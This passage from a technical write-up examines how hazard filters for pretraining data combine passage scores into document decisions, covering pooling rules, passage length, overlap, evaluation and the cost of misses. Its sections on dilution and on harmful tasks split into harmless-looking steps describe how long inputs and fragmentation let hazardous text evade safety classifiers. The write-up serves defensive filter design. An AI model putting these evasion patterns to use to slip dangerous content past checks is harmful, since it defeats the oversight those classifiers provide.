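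The noisy-or system failed because it could match an utterance's label without giving any instance a high score. In one utterance of 130 instances, it scored a sound at about 0.02 in every instance. Noisy-or combined these into a score of 0.93 for the utterance, so training treated the sound as already found. Noisy-or also penalised false alarms too heavily. The scores of neighbouring instances rise and fall together, but it counted one mistaken peak of seven instances as seven independent mistakes, giving a loss of at least 48, where the max would give 15.5. Passages from one document are correlated too, so noisy-or would probably have both problems in a hazard filter. For clips with vehicle sounds, however, noisy-or identified which sounds were present about as well as the max did (F1 of 49.6 against 50.1) and was worse only at locating them.

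The audio results are old and come from networks that learned mostly from the clips themselves, whereas a hazard filter can start from a pretrained text model that already represents meaning well. Each clip of vehicle sounds also held only 100 instances, far fewer than the passages in a very long book. The effect of the gradients probably carries over to text, because the gradients depend on the formulas and not on the type of data.

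### Matching the rule used in training to the rule used to filter

Training with a pooling function makes the document score S accurate but doesn't ensure that the individual passage scores are. Errors in the passage scores can then lead to wrong decisions if a filter combines them with a different rule. After noisy-or training, a hazardous document might consist of many passages that each score 0.02, and the max rule would keep it. After attention training, a benign document might contain passages that score 0.90, and the max rule would drop it. Training with the mean raises the scores of harmless passages along with dangerous ones, so the max rule drops too many benign documents.

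McFee and colleagues judged every model by its highest score over time, whichever function they had trained it with, so their results show how a mismatch between training and evaluation can hurt performance. One of their collections has 10,000 artificial ten-second street recordings in which each sound lasts at most three seconds. On whole recordings, the model trained with the max had an F1 of 0.742, and the model trained with the mean had 0.543. Auto-pooling reached 0.757, close to the 0.762 of a model trained on exact timings.

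The result was reversed on the collection of vehicle and warning sounds, where a sound typically fills at least 40% of the clip. Under the max rule, the mean-trained model scored 0.397 and the max-trained one scored 0.257. Auto-pooling was again best, at 0.454. Training with the rule the filter will use is therefore a sensible starting point, but it doesn't guarantee the best filter, because the max trains poorly even when it is the right rule for the final decision. If the filter will use the max rule, these results favour training with a function that starts broad and can sharpen towards the max. The developer should then set the threshold using the filter's own rule.

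### A recent test on text

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the reasoning of language models. They trained a model to find the first wrong step in a solution to a mathematics problem, using only whether the final answer was right. Each solution was a bag whose instances were the solution up to step 1, up to step 2 and so on. An instance was positive if it contained an error.

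Their first attempt used max pooling and failed because the model gave scores near zero to every step except the last. The complete solution contains all the earlier steps and is enough to predict the label. Passages don't contain one another, so a hazard filter should avoid this exact failure. But a similar one could occur if a single easy clue, such as a journal's name in the header, predicts the label of every hazardous document.

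Jia and colleagues replaced the max with an exponential softmax of adjustable sharpness, as McFee and colleagues did, but set the sharpness by hand. They also treated the weights as constants when computing the gradient, because otherwise passages that already score high get an extra push, which can make an early mistake permanent. Fixing the weights raised the average F1 for finding the first error from 62.5 to 64.3. Their method beat the mean, attention and two other pooling functions, and came close to a model trained on labels for every step. On reasoning from 14 subjects, including law and chemistry, it scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for the model trained on step labels.

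They also prove that, with enough sharpness, the expected loss is lowest only when every instance gets its true label. The proof requires a limit on how many times more often any harmless instance appears in positive bags than in negative ones. A hazard filter can meet this condition if a harmless methods paragraph is ten times as common in hazardous papers as in benign ones, but not if the paragraph appears only in hazardous papers. The developer can reduce that problem by including benign documents that are as similar as possible to the hazardous ones. The proof concerns the best possible solution with unlimited data, and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

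Another experiment by Jia and colleagues is relevant to documents like A, which a hurried labeller may mark as benign. When they replaced 20% of the correct solutions in their training set with flawed ones but kept the label "correct", the average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. The replacements were random, however, while a labeller's mistakes follow a pattern. A labelling model like Glarou and Jaggi's, which labelled documents by their main subject, would probably mark almost every document like A as benign, and training can't teach a rule to detect a kind of hazard that the labels always miss.

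The method still needs some detailed labels. Jia and colleagues chose the sharpness by checking against examples with step labels, and the best value was 5 in one of their comparisons and about 33 on the 14 subjects. Their bags usually held fewer than a few dozen instances, and they say it is uncertain whether the method works for bags of hundreds or thousands. At a sharpness of 5, document A scores 0.73 with 20 passages but 0.09 with 1,000.

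### Whether hazard filters use it

Among the openly described filters, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier, trained on averaged embeddings, is the closest to multiple-instance learning. Ilse and colleagues call this the embedding-level approach. But the average is fixed in advance, so the classifier learns how to score a document, not how much weight to give each passage. O'Brien and colleagues also chose their rule, the maximum, in advance. Rathi and Radford's main method scores tokens and doesn't need a document decision. Companies reveal little about their pretraining, so some may use learned rules they haven't described.

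A developer could train such a rule with little memory by computing each passage's embedding once and keeping it fixed, which leaves very little to train. Training a whole classifier on a document of 100 passages would instead mean holding the calculations for about 51,000 tokens in memory at once. Getting enough long labelled documents like A is harder, and the developer may have to make them by planting hazardous paragraphs in benign texts. But the developer would then know exactly where each planted paragraph is and could label the passages directly.

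General language models have also made detailed labels much cheaper. Rathi and Radford used one to label individual sentences, and a developer could ask one to mark the dangerous passages in documents that experts have already judged hazardous. Learning from document labels alone makes most sense when a model can't reliably find the dangerous passages, as may happen with new or highly specialised hazards, or when the hazard is spread across the document, as in document D, so that no single passage deserves its own label.

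## How does passage length change the result of each rule?

Every rule described so far uses passage scores, which depend on how long the developer makes the passages. In a long passage, benign text dilutes a short dangerous paragraph. Shorter passages reduce this dilution, but the document then has more of them, so the max rule has more chances to drop it by mistake. Short passages also give the classifier less context for judging whether a worrying sentence belongs to a recipe or a history book.

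The table describes a 100,000-token book with one dangerous paragraph of 200 tokens. Its last column instead applies the earlier formula for independent passages to a benign book of the same length, with a passage false-positive rate of 0.1%. The longest passage length is the context window of ModernBERT, the classifier O'Brien and colleagues used.

| Passage length | Passages in the book | Paragraph's share of its passage | Chance that the max rule drops a benign book |
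|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 13 | 2% | 1% |
| 512 tokens | 196 | 39% | 18% |
| 128 tokens | 782 | 78% to 100% | 54% |

When passages are 128 tokens long, the paragraph is longer than one passage, so it always spans two or three. The table gives the share for the passage that contains the most of the paragraph.

In practice, the passage false-positive rate would not stay at 0.1% for all three lengths. Some mistakes come from isolated triggers, such as an odd term, and a longer passage is likely to contain more of them. Suppose 0.1% of 512-token stretches of benign text contain a trigger, and one trigger is enough to push a passage of any length over the threshold. Passages of 8,192 tokens then have a false-positive rate of 1.6%, and the max rule drops the benign book about 18% of the time at either length. Other mistakes become rarer in long passages, because the classifier can use the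 surrounding text to recognize that a suspicious sentence is harmless. The false-positive rate at each length depends on which kind of mistake the classifier makes more often, so a developer has to measure it.

### How much classifiers lose to dilution

In the most thorough recent test, *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) studied 15 safety classifiers built to check messages to and from a chatbot. They took short texts that public benchmarks label safe or unsafe and added Wikipedia text around each to reach a total of 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the classifiers caught 76% of the unsafe texts at 256 words and 25% at 32,768. When they instead filled the whole length with copies of the unsafe text, so that no harmless text diluted it, the share the classifiers caught fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore caused most of the loss in the first test.

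They also grouped the results by the unsafe text's share of the input. The classifiers caught 74% of unsafe prompts and 84% of unsafe answers when the unsafe text made up at least half of the input, but about a third of each when it made up less than 0.5%. The dangerous paragraph in the book makes up 2% of an 8,192-token passage, which falls between these two ranges.

The loss seems to start with attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight these models give each token. In the six models that Chen, Wu and Hu examined closely, the weight on the unsafe text fell three- to fivefold between the shortest and longest inputs. Letting the models see only the unsafe text in inputs of 8,192 words or more raised recall from 48% to 70%. In prompts of 16,384 words, the classifiers caught unsafe text at the beginning or end 31 points more often than text in the middle. They also did 2 to 4 points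 better when the Wikipedia text was on a related subject. A recipe in the middle of an unrelated passage is therefore probably the hardest to find.

A hazard filter may lose less than this, because its developers can train the classifier on long passages, whereas the developers of these 15 models used mostly short texts. At the longest length, the most robust model, which has 20 billion parameters, still caught 69% of unsafe texts, while two others caught almost none.

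### What splitting gained and cost

Chen, Wu and Hu next split the long inputs into passages and applied the max rule, flagging an input if the classifier flagged any of its passages. The table gives averages for six models on inputs of 32,768 words. The recall figures for split inputs are approximate, calculated from the paper's F1 scores and false-positive rates.

| Passage length | Passages | Safe inputs flagged | Unsafe inputs caught |
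|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | 1 | 16% | 29% |
| 512 words | 64 | 35% | about 79% |
| 256 words | 128 | 45% | about 85% |
| 128 words | 256 | 58% | about 90% |
| 64 words | 512 | 75% | about 95% |

Splitting more than doubled recall, and each further halving of the passages increased both the number of unsafe inputs caught and the number of safe ones flagged. We can measure how well each setting separates unsafe from safe inputs by converting its row into the gap between two normal distributions that would produce it. The gap is about 0.4 without splitting, 1.2 at 512 and 256 words, 1.1 at 128 and 1.0 at 64, so most of the benefit came from the first split. Below 256 words, shortening the passages had much the same effect as lowering the threshold.

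The F1 scores don't reflect this problem, since they stay between 76 and 78 for all four passage lengths. More than half of the test inputs were unsafe, so false alarms hardly affect the score. In a pretraining corpus, where nearly every document is benign, a filter with these error rates would remove at least a third of the long documents.

Many of the false alarms came from the safe benchmark texts, some of which were written to look unsafe. Even at 256 words and without splitting, the classifiers flagged 14% of the safe inputs. If we treat passages as independent and the six models as one, each added Wikipedia passage had a false-positive rate of about 0.4% at 512 words and 0.2% at 64. The rate roughly halved while the number of passages rose eightfold, so neither the false-positive rate per passage nor the number of false positives per token was constant. Chen, Wu and Hu had already removed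 any stretch of Wikipedia that a set of safety classifiers flagged, so unfiltered text would raise more false alarms.

### What a short passage leaves out

Splitting can also hide a hazard that becomes clear only when the classifier reads several parts together. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, breaks harmful tasks into steps that look harmless one at a time. One safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, flagged 4% of the tasks when it read only the first step, 12% with two steps, 22% with three and 27% with all of them. Three versions of another classifier rose from 1% to 2% at the start to 15% to 17%. These figures suggest that a document like D, whose hazard runs thinly through the whole text, needs longer passages, although the classifiers missed most of the tasks even when they read every step. The figures don't show how many harmless tasks the classifiers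 would flag if they read more steps.

A filter can get some of the benefits of both long and short passages by reading a long stretch of text once and scoring parts of it separately. Search systems have a version of this called late chunking. According to *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026), late chunking runs the model over the long text first and then averages the results within each passage, so each passage's embedding keeps information from its surroundings. A hazard filter could read 8,192 tokens together and produce sixteen scores, one for every 512 tokens. Rathi and Radford apply the same idea to the smallest unit by scoring every token separately.

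### Where the cuts fall

A filter that cuts the text every 512 tokens has a 39% chance of splitting a dangerous 200-token paragraph, because the paragraph can start at 512 different positions within a passage and runs past the next cut from 199 of them. In the worst case, each passage gets 100 tokens of the paragraph, so the dangerous text makes up 20% of each passage instead of 39% of one. Each part may also look less dangerous alone, for example if one lists the materials and the other the steps.

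Overlapping windows reduce the problem because each passage repeats the end of the previous one. If the overlap is at least 199 tokens, some passage always contains the whole paragraph. The table gives the results for 512-token passages.

| Overlap | Chance that no passage holds the whole paragraph | Extra text to classify |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | None |
| 26 tokens (5%) | 36% | 5% |
| 51 tokens (10%) | 32% | 11% |
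| 128 tokens (25%) | 18% | 33% |
| 199 tokens (39%) | 0% | 64% |
| 256 tokens (50%) | 0% | 100% |

Systems that look up passages to help a chatbot answer questions commonly use small overlaps. *DCD* (2026) describes one that uses 5% to 10% and states that 5% is typically enough to preserve continuity. In a hazard filter, an overlap that small would leave the paragraph split about a third of the time. Overlap adds proportionally much less text when passages are long. With 8,192-token passages, an overlap of 199 tokens adds only 2%.

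Overlap also makes the max rule more likely to drop a benign document, because it creates more passages that could be wrongly flagged. With an overlap of 199 tokens, the book has 319 passages instead of 196, and at a constant false positive rate of 0.1% per passage, the chance of dropping a benign book rises from 18% to 27%. The real increase would be smaller, since overlapping passages share text and tend to be misclassified together.

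Overlap can make the top-k rule count one paragraph twice, as it can with the count rule. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) notes the same problem in search, where half-overlapping passages can lead a system to return two from the same region of a document. Suppose the recipe in document A and the livestock chapter in document B, the veterinary handbook, each fall inside two overlapping passages. Under the top-3 rule, A's score rises from 0.31 to 0.61 and B's from 0.28 to 0.42, while D stays at 0.35. The gap between A and B widens, but D now scores below B, so no threshold sorts all three correctly. A simple remedy is to take the highest-scoring passage, ignore every passage that overlaps with it, and then look for the next highest.

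A developer can instead cut at natural boundaries. *An Exploration of Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Efficient Long Document Classification* (Chalkidis, Dai and colleagues, 2022) groups whole sentences into segments of up to 128 tokens. This keeps sentences intact and needs much less padding than giving each sentence its own segment. Cutting at paragraphs or headings would keep the dangerous paragraph whole whenever it fits in one passage. But the passages would vary in length, and a threshold set for 500-token passages may be wrong for a 30-token paragraph. Extracted text may also have lost its headings and paragraph breaks.

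Cutting the book into equal passages leaves a shorter one at the end. With passages of 8,192 tokens, the last one has 1,696; with 512, it has 160; and with 128, it has 32. The embedding benchmark discards a last fragment shorter than a quarter of the passage length. At 8,192 tokens, this rule would leave the book's last 1,696 tokens unscored, including any dangerous appendix in them. Starting the last passage earlier, so that it has full length and ends where the book ends, avoids both the unscored text and the unreliable score of a tiny passage.

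Shorter passages need less computation for attention, but they can add other processing. A classifier that works from written instructions has to process them again for every passage. Chen, Wu and Hu tested a method that processes each input whole and, if it finds nothing, splits it at a length chosen for that input's size. At 32,768 words, the method processed 2.9 times as many tokens as a single pass.

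### The length that suits each rule

For the max rule, we can roughly estimate the combined effect of dilution and the number of passages. Suppose each token adds a little evidence to its passage's score, with independent noise, and benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 at every length. The paragraph then raises a passage's score in proportion to the number of the paragraph's tokens in that passage, divided by the square root of the passage's length. We set the rise at 4, as in the normal model, when a 512-token passage holds the whole paragraph. In the table, each threshold drops 1% of benign books, passages don't overlap, and recall is averaged over all possible positions of the cuts between passages.

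| Passage length | Threshold | Largest rise from the paragraph | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 3.17 | 1.0 | about 2% |
| 512 tokens | 3.88 | 4.0 | about 42% |
| 128 tokens | 4.21 | 5.1 | about 78% |

Splitting the book into passages of 128 tokens instead of 8,192 produces 60 times as many passages but raises the threshold by only a third. Dilution has a much larger effect than this increase. If passages overlap enough to keep the paragraph whole, recall at 512 tokens rises to about 50%.

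The calculation favours short passages too strongly, though. A good classifier can focus on one suspicious sentence in a long passage, so it loses less at 8,192 tokens than one that simply sums over tokens. The calculation also doesn't account for the context missing from a 128-token passage. In the *LongGuard* results, separation stopped improving at about 256 words, a little over 300 tokens. The max rule therefore probably works best with passages of a few hundred tokens, somewhat longer than the shortest dangerous text the developer wants to catch.

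The mean rule depends much less on length. If scores add up evidence token by token, the book's average is the same however the filter cuts it. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a single high-scoring passage raises the average less when passages are shorter. A passage that scores 0.90 among others at 0.02 raises the book's average by 0.0045 at 512 tokens and by 0.0011 at 128. The mean rule suits spread-out hazards, which are easier to recognise with more context, so it works best with the longest passages that the classifier can read reliably.

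For the top-k rule, k should match the number of passages that the dangerous stretch fills, so the developer has to change k when the passage length changes. For a 1,500-token protocol, a k of 3 suits 512-token passages and a k of 12 suits 128-token passages, because both cover 1,536 tokens. Keeping k at 3 with 128-token passages would cover only 384 tokens. The 200-token paragraph mostly fills two 128-token passages, so a k of 2 would include nearly all of it with little benign text. The rule works best when passages are shorter than the dangerous stretch. With 8,192-token passages, a k of 3 would average the paragraph's already diluted passage with two benign ones.

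Passage length changes the count rule most. A two-flag rule will almost never catch a single hazardous paragraph with 8,192-token passages, because normally only one passage contains it. With 128-token passages, the paragraph always falls in at least two passages and can trigger both flags. But if the false-positive rate per passage stays at 0.1%, the two-flag rule drops a benign book about 0.01% of the time at 8,192 tokens, 1.7% at 512 and 18% at 128.

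A fixed-fraction rule can behave like a different rule when the passage length changes. Suppose a filter drops documents when at least 5% of their passages score above the cut-off. At 8,192 tokens, one flag among the book's 13 passages is enough, so the filter works like the max rule. It needs 10 flags at 512 tokens and 40 at 128 tokens, both more than a single paragraph can produce. A developer who copies a count or a fraction from another filter also has to copy its passage length.

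### What long-document classification found

Researchers had compared passage lengths on ordinary long documents before the safety tests. Their systems predict subjects or diagnoses, and most use a second model to combine the passages, so the results apply only indirectly to fixed rules. In *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification*, Dai, Darkner and colleagues (2022) compared segment lengths on four collections. On hospital discharge notes averaging about 2,300 tokens, performance began to fall once segments were longer than 128 tokens. Longer segments did better on European Court of Human Rights cases of about the same length. This may be because a legal violation often emerges from a sequence of events, while a note can mention a diagnosis in a single line. The best length was 256 tokens for newsgroup posts and 128 for news articles sorted by political bias.

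In these experiments, overlapping the segments so that each repeated the last quarter of the one before improved performance on both the hospital notes and the court cases. Splitting at paragraphs did not help on the court cases, and on the hospital notes it did much worse than splitting into equal lengths.

Dai and colleagues also measured how much F1 falls when a model is given only the opening of a document. On the hospital notes, a model given the first 512 tokens had an F1 of 56.1, and one given 4,096 tokens split into segments had 69.5. Doubling the limit to 8,192 tokens added only 0.6. On the court cases, F1 was 73.5 with the first 512 tokens, 79.0 with 512 tokens from random places and 81.1 with the segments. The difference was negligible for the newsgroup posts, which averaged about 600 tokens.

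The choice of combining method mattered more in an earlier study of clinical notes. *Classifying Long Clinical Documents with Pre-trained Transformers* (Su, Miller and colleagues, 2021) split the discharge summaries of 1,237 patients into 202-token passages, embedded each passage and trained several methods of combining the embeddings. The task was to decide, for obesity and each of 15 related diseases, whether the patient had it. The scores are F1 values averaged over the 16 decisions.

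| How the model reads the summary | F1 |
|---|---|
| Small transformer over the passage embeddings | 0.743 |
| Convolution, then the largest values | 0.682 |
| Average of the passage embeddings | 0.562 |
| First 512 tokens only | 0.600 |

Averaging did worse than ignoring everything after the first 512 tokens, which may be because a diagnosis that appears in only one or two passages gets lost in the average. On a second collection, where the task was to find severe chest injuries, a simple word-counting method beat all of the neural ones, with an AUROC of 0.910 against 0.886 for the best of them. Su and colleagues suspected that this task depended on a few key words. They also found that splitting between sentences made little difference.

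The model in *Length-Aware Multi-Kernel Transformer for Long Document Classification* (Han, Tsao and Huang, 2024) reads the hospital notes in segments of 128, 256 and 512 tokens at once. It scored 69.5, compared with 66.9 for a similar model with equal segments. Overlapping the segments brought no significant gain, in contrast to Dai and colleagues' result. A hazard filter could combine lengths in the same way, with short passages for recipes and long ones for spread-out hazards, if the allowed false positives are divided among the separate checks. It should also stagger the cuts, because when all three lengths start from the beginning of the document, every cut between 512-token passages is also a cut at 256 and 128 tokens, and a paragraph that crosses it is split at every length.

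### Training on one length and filtering at another

If developers train a classifier on short texts and the filter gives it 8,192 tokens, dangerous paragraphs are more diluted than any in its training data. This dilution caused failures in Chen, Wu and Hu's classifiers and in Google DeepMind's probes for long prompts. At 32,768 words, one of the classifiers gave no usable answer for 40% of the inputs, and another for 36%. Splitting the inputs helped most with the classifiers that handled length worst. Llama Guard 3 gained 26 points on average across five tests, while PolyGuard, which was already robust, gained nothing.

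The opposite mismatch is likely when developers train a classifier on whole documents and use it to filter short passages. A classifier trained on papers may rely on the title, the abstract or the overall structure of the text, which a passage from the middle of a book lacks. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier mainly on whole documents, so passages from the middle of a long book may have differed from its training data.

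Document length can matter even when the passage length stays the same. Han and colleagues tested four classifiers on documents grouped by length. The classifiers did best on medium-length documents and worse on those of about 400 or about 10,000 tokens. The main experiments cut documents off at 4,096 tokens, so the weaker results on the longest documents may come partly from text the classifiers never received.

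The safest remedy is to cut the classifier's training documents the same way the filter cuts the corpus, with the same length, overlap and treatment of the last passage. The training set should include passages from the middle of long benign documents and passages in which a dangerous paragraph fills only a small part. The developer should reset the threshold whenever the passage length changes, using benign documents scored at the new length, because the passage false-positive rate and the spread of scores both change with length.

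## How are the two errors measured, and what do they cost the trained model?

The classifier with the best F1 score does not always make the best filter. On Chen and colleagues' synthetic test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions had an F1 of 0.96, and a small fine-tuned model had 0.94. A two-step filter that combined them slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous knowledge, while filtering with the fine-tuned model alone lowered it. In Rathi and Radford's tests with their medical stand-in, the document classifier had an F1 of 0.941 and the token classifier 0.894, but the token classifier made the better filter.

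In the first case, the test documents were unlike the corpus because Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them as answers to exam questions. The harmful ones answered questions from WMDP, and the harmless ones answered MMLU questions in chemistry and biology. These answers are probably short and on one subject, so the test could not measure how a filter handles a harmful recipe on page 40 of a long document. In the second case, the two scores count different things. A document classifier gets full credit for flagging a document that is half medical, although the filter then removes the other half too.

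### How F1 hides the effect of length

Suppose a test set has 500 hazardous and 500 benign documents. In each group, 95% of the documents have one passage and 5% have 100, and every hazardous document has one dangerous passage. Under the normal model used earlier, the filter applies a threshold of 2.33 to every document.

| | Max rule | Mean rule |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the whole test set | 0.96 | 0.94 |
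| Long hazardous documents caught | 98% | 0% |
| Long benign documents dropped | 63% | 0% |
| Benign text dropped | 53% | 0.2% |

The max and mean rules have nearly the same F1 score, although the max rule discards more than half of the benign text and the mean rule misses every long hazardous document. Short documents determine the score because there are so many of them.

F1 also depends on how common hazardous documents are in the test set. The filter described earlier, with a recall of 90% and a document false-positive rate of 1%, has an F1 of 0.94 when half of the documents are hazardous and 0.15 when one in a thousand is. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on this proportion, so they are better figures to report, separately for each range of document lengths.

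### Planting a known paragraph

The direct way to measure recall on documents like A, the company history with a recipe in one footnote, is to make them:

1. Take benign documents from the corpus itself, grouped by length, for example around 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 passages. Include texts on subjects close to the hazard.
2. Insert a hazardous paragraph at a random point in each. Use paragraphs of several lengths, such as 100, 200 and 1,500 tokens.
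3. Score every document twice, with the planted paragraph and without it.
4. Choose the threshold for each rule so that all the rules drop the same share of benign tokens, then compare their recall in each length group.

Each document is scored twice, with and without planted material, because a rule can drop a document for reasons unrelated to that material. At a threshold of 2.33, the max rule drops 98% of 100-passage documents with planted material, but it also drops 63% of the same documents with nothing planted.

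A classifier may also react to a planted paragraph for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a sudden change of style in a company history. Planting a harmless paragraph from another document controls for this, because a classifier that responds only to the hazard should score it low. A developer could imitate document D, whose hazard runs thinly through the text, by spreading the steps of one protocol across many passages. This is harder to do convincingly, and the result is probably easier to detect than a real text of this kind.

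With 100 planted documents in a group, a measured recall of 61% is accurate to about 10 percentage points either way, and 400 documents halve that margin. Measuring a document false-positive rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 benign documents. It is possible to find 1,500 books of 1,000 passages each in a large corpus, but checking that they contain nothing hazardous takes a lot of reading.

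The tests of chatbot safety classifiers on long inputs used a similar design, with Wikipedia text or computer code as padding. Neither Chen and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues report such a test for their filters.

### Auditing what the filter dropped and kept

Planted paragraphs test the filter only on hazards the developer thought of. An audit, in which people read a sample of the filter's real decisions, can find the others. Auditing the dropped documents requires only a small sample. In the earlier example, a corpus of a million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and the filter removes 900 of them along with 9,990 benign ones. Among 1,000 dropped documents chosen at random, about 83 would be hazardous, which is enough to estimate the filter's precision to within two points.

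A filter's precision can be bounded without reading any documents, because it can never exceed the share of the corpus that is hazardous divided by the share that the filter removes. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran an existing safety classifier over a 500-billion-token corpus, rating each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They treated a rating of 3 or more as harmful, which covered 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5%. Their classifier covers harmful content of every kind, so many of those ratings may be right. But if a developer removed the same 5.5% to get rid of weapons knowledge that made up 0.1% of the tokens, at most 1.8% of the removed text could be weapons knowledge.

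Auditing the kept documents is much harder. In the example, 989,110 documents remain and 100 of them are hazardous. A random sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none, and finding three would take a sample of about 30,000. A developer can find more by reading mostly documents that scored just below the threshold. If half of the misses were in the highest-scoring 1% of kept documents, a sample of 1,000 from that group would contain about five. The developer then has to weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its size.

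That method finds near misses but not documents that score very low because of dilution. A better way to compare two rules is to sample the documents on which they disagree. If the max rule drops a document and the mean rule keeps it, reading the document shows which rule was right, while documents on which both agree don't show which rule is better. Many of the sampled documents would be long with one high-scoring passage, so reviewers could start with that passage.

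Chen and colleagues reviewed samples by hand and found that the samples matched the material the team wanted to remove. They describe doing this only for flagged samples, so the review is evidence about precision but not about misses.

### What a miss leaves in the data

The harm from a miss depends on how much the model learns from what is left. Marosi and Antal (2026) measured this with harmless skills in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. Most of their experiments used models that learn chess from game records, and the skill they withheld was responding to check, which arises on about 7% of boards.

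In one experiment they discarded games containing a check, with a chosen recall γ, and refilled the corpus with further games filtered in the same way. The share of check positions that remained, compared with unfiltered data, was

f = (1 − γ) / (0.058 + 0.942(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the share of games with a check that survive the filter, and the denominator is the amount of text that survives it. Games without a check hold 5.8% of the moves and always survive. The other 94.2% of moves are in games with a check, which survive only when the filter misses them. The same reasoning applies to any hazard, with the share of text in hazardous documents in place of 94.2%.

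| Recall of the filter | Check positions left | Left if hazardous documents hold 0.1% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 50% |
| 90% | 66% | 10% |
| 99% | 15% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 0.1% |

When nearly every document contains the unwanted material, a filter with 90% recall removes only a third of it, because many of the documents that replace the removed ones contain it too. When the hazard is rare, the share left is the share the filter misses. These figures apply only if every hazardous document is equally likely to be missed. If an aggregation rule mostly misses long documents, the share of hazardous text left can be different.

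Marosi and Antal also filtered astronomy, Chinese and the programming language Rust out of web text. Their classifier read only the first 512 tokens of each document. By changing only the threshold, they could reduce astronomy to 10% of its original tokens, Rust to 3% and Chinese to 1%. To go lower, they also had to remove documents using the labels that defined each subject. Some of the remaining tokens may have survived because the classifier read only the start of each document, but Marosi and Antal did not test this.

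### How long the filter delays a skill

To assess delay, Marosi and Antal compared models at the same stage of general progress, measured by prediction error on all the other text. This error, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), falls as a model improves. A filter delays a skill if the model has to reach a lower error on that text before it shows the skill.

Most of the chess runs thinned the data instead of dropping whole games. The model still read every move, but only a fraction f of the replies to check counted in training. A curve fitted to 50 of these runs gives a delay of 0.77 × (1 − f^0.28) nats. Keeping half of the examples delays the skill by 0.14 nats, keeping 10% by 0.37, and keeping 3% by 0.48. With a delay of 0.37 nats, the model must give about 44% more probability to the right answer elsewhere before it catches up. Dropping whole games delayed the skill 87% as much as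 thinning did when 10% of the check positions remained, and 78% as much when 3% remained.

The curve shows that a point of recall adds the most delay when recall is already high. For a rare hazard, raising recall from 90% to 97% adds nearly as much delay as raising it from zero to 50%. A rule that gives up a few points of recall to keep more benign text may therefore lose more delay than the small drop in recall suggests.

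Leaks also matter more as models improve. In one comparison, Marosi and Antal followed models while their error on other text fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, measuring skill by the odds of choosing a legal escape over an illegal one. Over that range, the gap in skill between an unfiltered model and one trained with 30% of the examples left in widened by a factor of about 1.25. With none left in, the gap widened by a factor of four. The delay hardly changed between models of 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters.

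Even perfect recall would not leave a model completely ignorant of the filtered material. Chess models trained only on games without a check learned much of how to answer one from the rest of the game. When they met a check, they put about half of their probability on legal replies, compared with 85% to 91% for models trained on all games. They were almost as good at ordering the legal replies, ranking the move actually played first in 65% to 68% of games, against 68% to 71% for models trained on all games.

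Related material contributed disproportionately to what the model could work out from the rest of the data. When Marosi and Antal also withheld training on positions where the king was not in check but a move would expose it, the amount the model could work out fell by 63%, compared with 33% or 19% when they withheld random groups of positions. By analogy, the benign virology texts that the max rule drops by mistake may teach the model something about the hazard. Dropping them could make the filter a little more effective, but the model would also learn less ordinary biology.

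### How cheaply the model learns it later

A miss also makes it easier to teach the finished model the withheld material later. Marosi and Antal trained small chess models on data from which they had removed either all of the replies to check or all but 3%. When they then trained the models on the missing replies, those that had seen 3% needed only a quarter as much further training as the others to learn to answer check.

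Their largest filtering test used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text with 3% of its Rust documents left. Given further Rust text, the model correctly predicted 52% of the terms that require knowledge of the language, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. Its code compiled in 18% of attempts, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. They then continued training the filtered model on unfiltered text. Half of the gap in predicting terms closed after 9.4 million tokens, of which only about 21,000 were Rust. The unfiltered model had needed 450 million tokens to reach the same level from scratch.

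This is much faster than the recovery in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, where the filtered models resisted training on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text. The two tests differ in many ways. Rust probably resembles other programming languages that the filter left in, and predicting its vocabulary is easier than answering questions about biothreats. Marosi and Antal also point out that 300 million tokens was only 0.055% of the tokens O'Brien and colleagues' models were pretrained on. The Rust result comes from a single training run, but it is a reason to doubt that a filter which leaves 3% of a subject in the corpus will keep a determined person from restoring the model's knowledge of that subject.

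### Anthropic's filter

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples, because a model trained on less data might score worse for that reason alone. At the threshold of 0.939, which gave the drop on hazardous questions reported earlier, the filter caused no significant drop on the ordinary tests.

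Varying the threshold produced a curve of safety against usefulness. An overly aggressive filter mainly damaged knowledge of chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the hazard. Mathematics scores were noisy, falling at some thresholds and rising at others. Adding a list of dangerous names as a parallel filter gave no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that contained those names.

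The two-step filter's failure is a sign that the remedy proposed earlier, having a stronger model reread whatever the first classifier flags, could also fail. Chen and colleagues suggest that the real pretraining documents differed too much from the synthetic ones, and that written instructions may capture harm less well than labelled examples. If the second step cleared documents that the first had flagged, it probably cleared some that should have been removed. O'Brien and colleagues' second reader, which they had trained on labelled documents, did not have this problem. Developers should therefore test a second reader on real flagged passages before relying on it.

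The post describes a score for each document and a threshold, but it doesn't explain how the classifier read documents longer than its window, including whether it split them and how it combined the scores. The filter's modest effect might come from a good aggregation rule with a mediocre classifier, or from a mediocre rule with a good classifier.

### Cutting the passage and keeping the document

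So far the filter has kept or dropped whole documents. It could instead remove only the passages that score above the threshold, which would make the aggregation rule unnecessary. In document A, it would remove the recipe and keep the other 95% of the company history.

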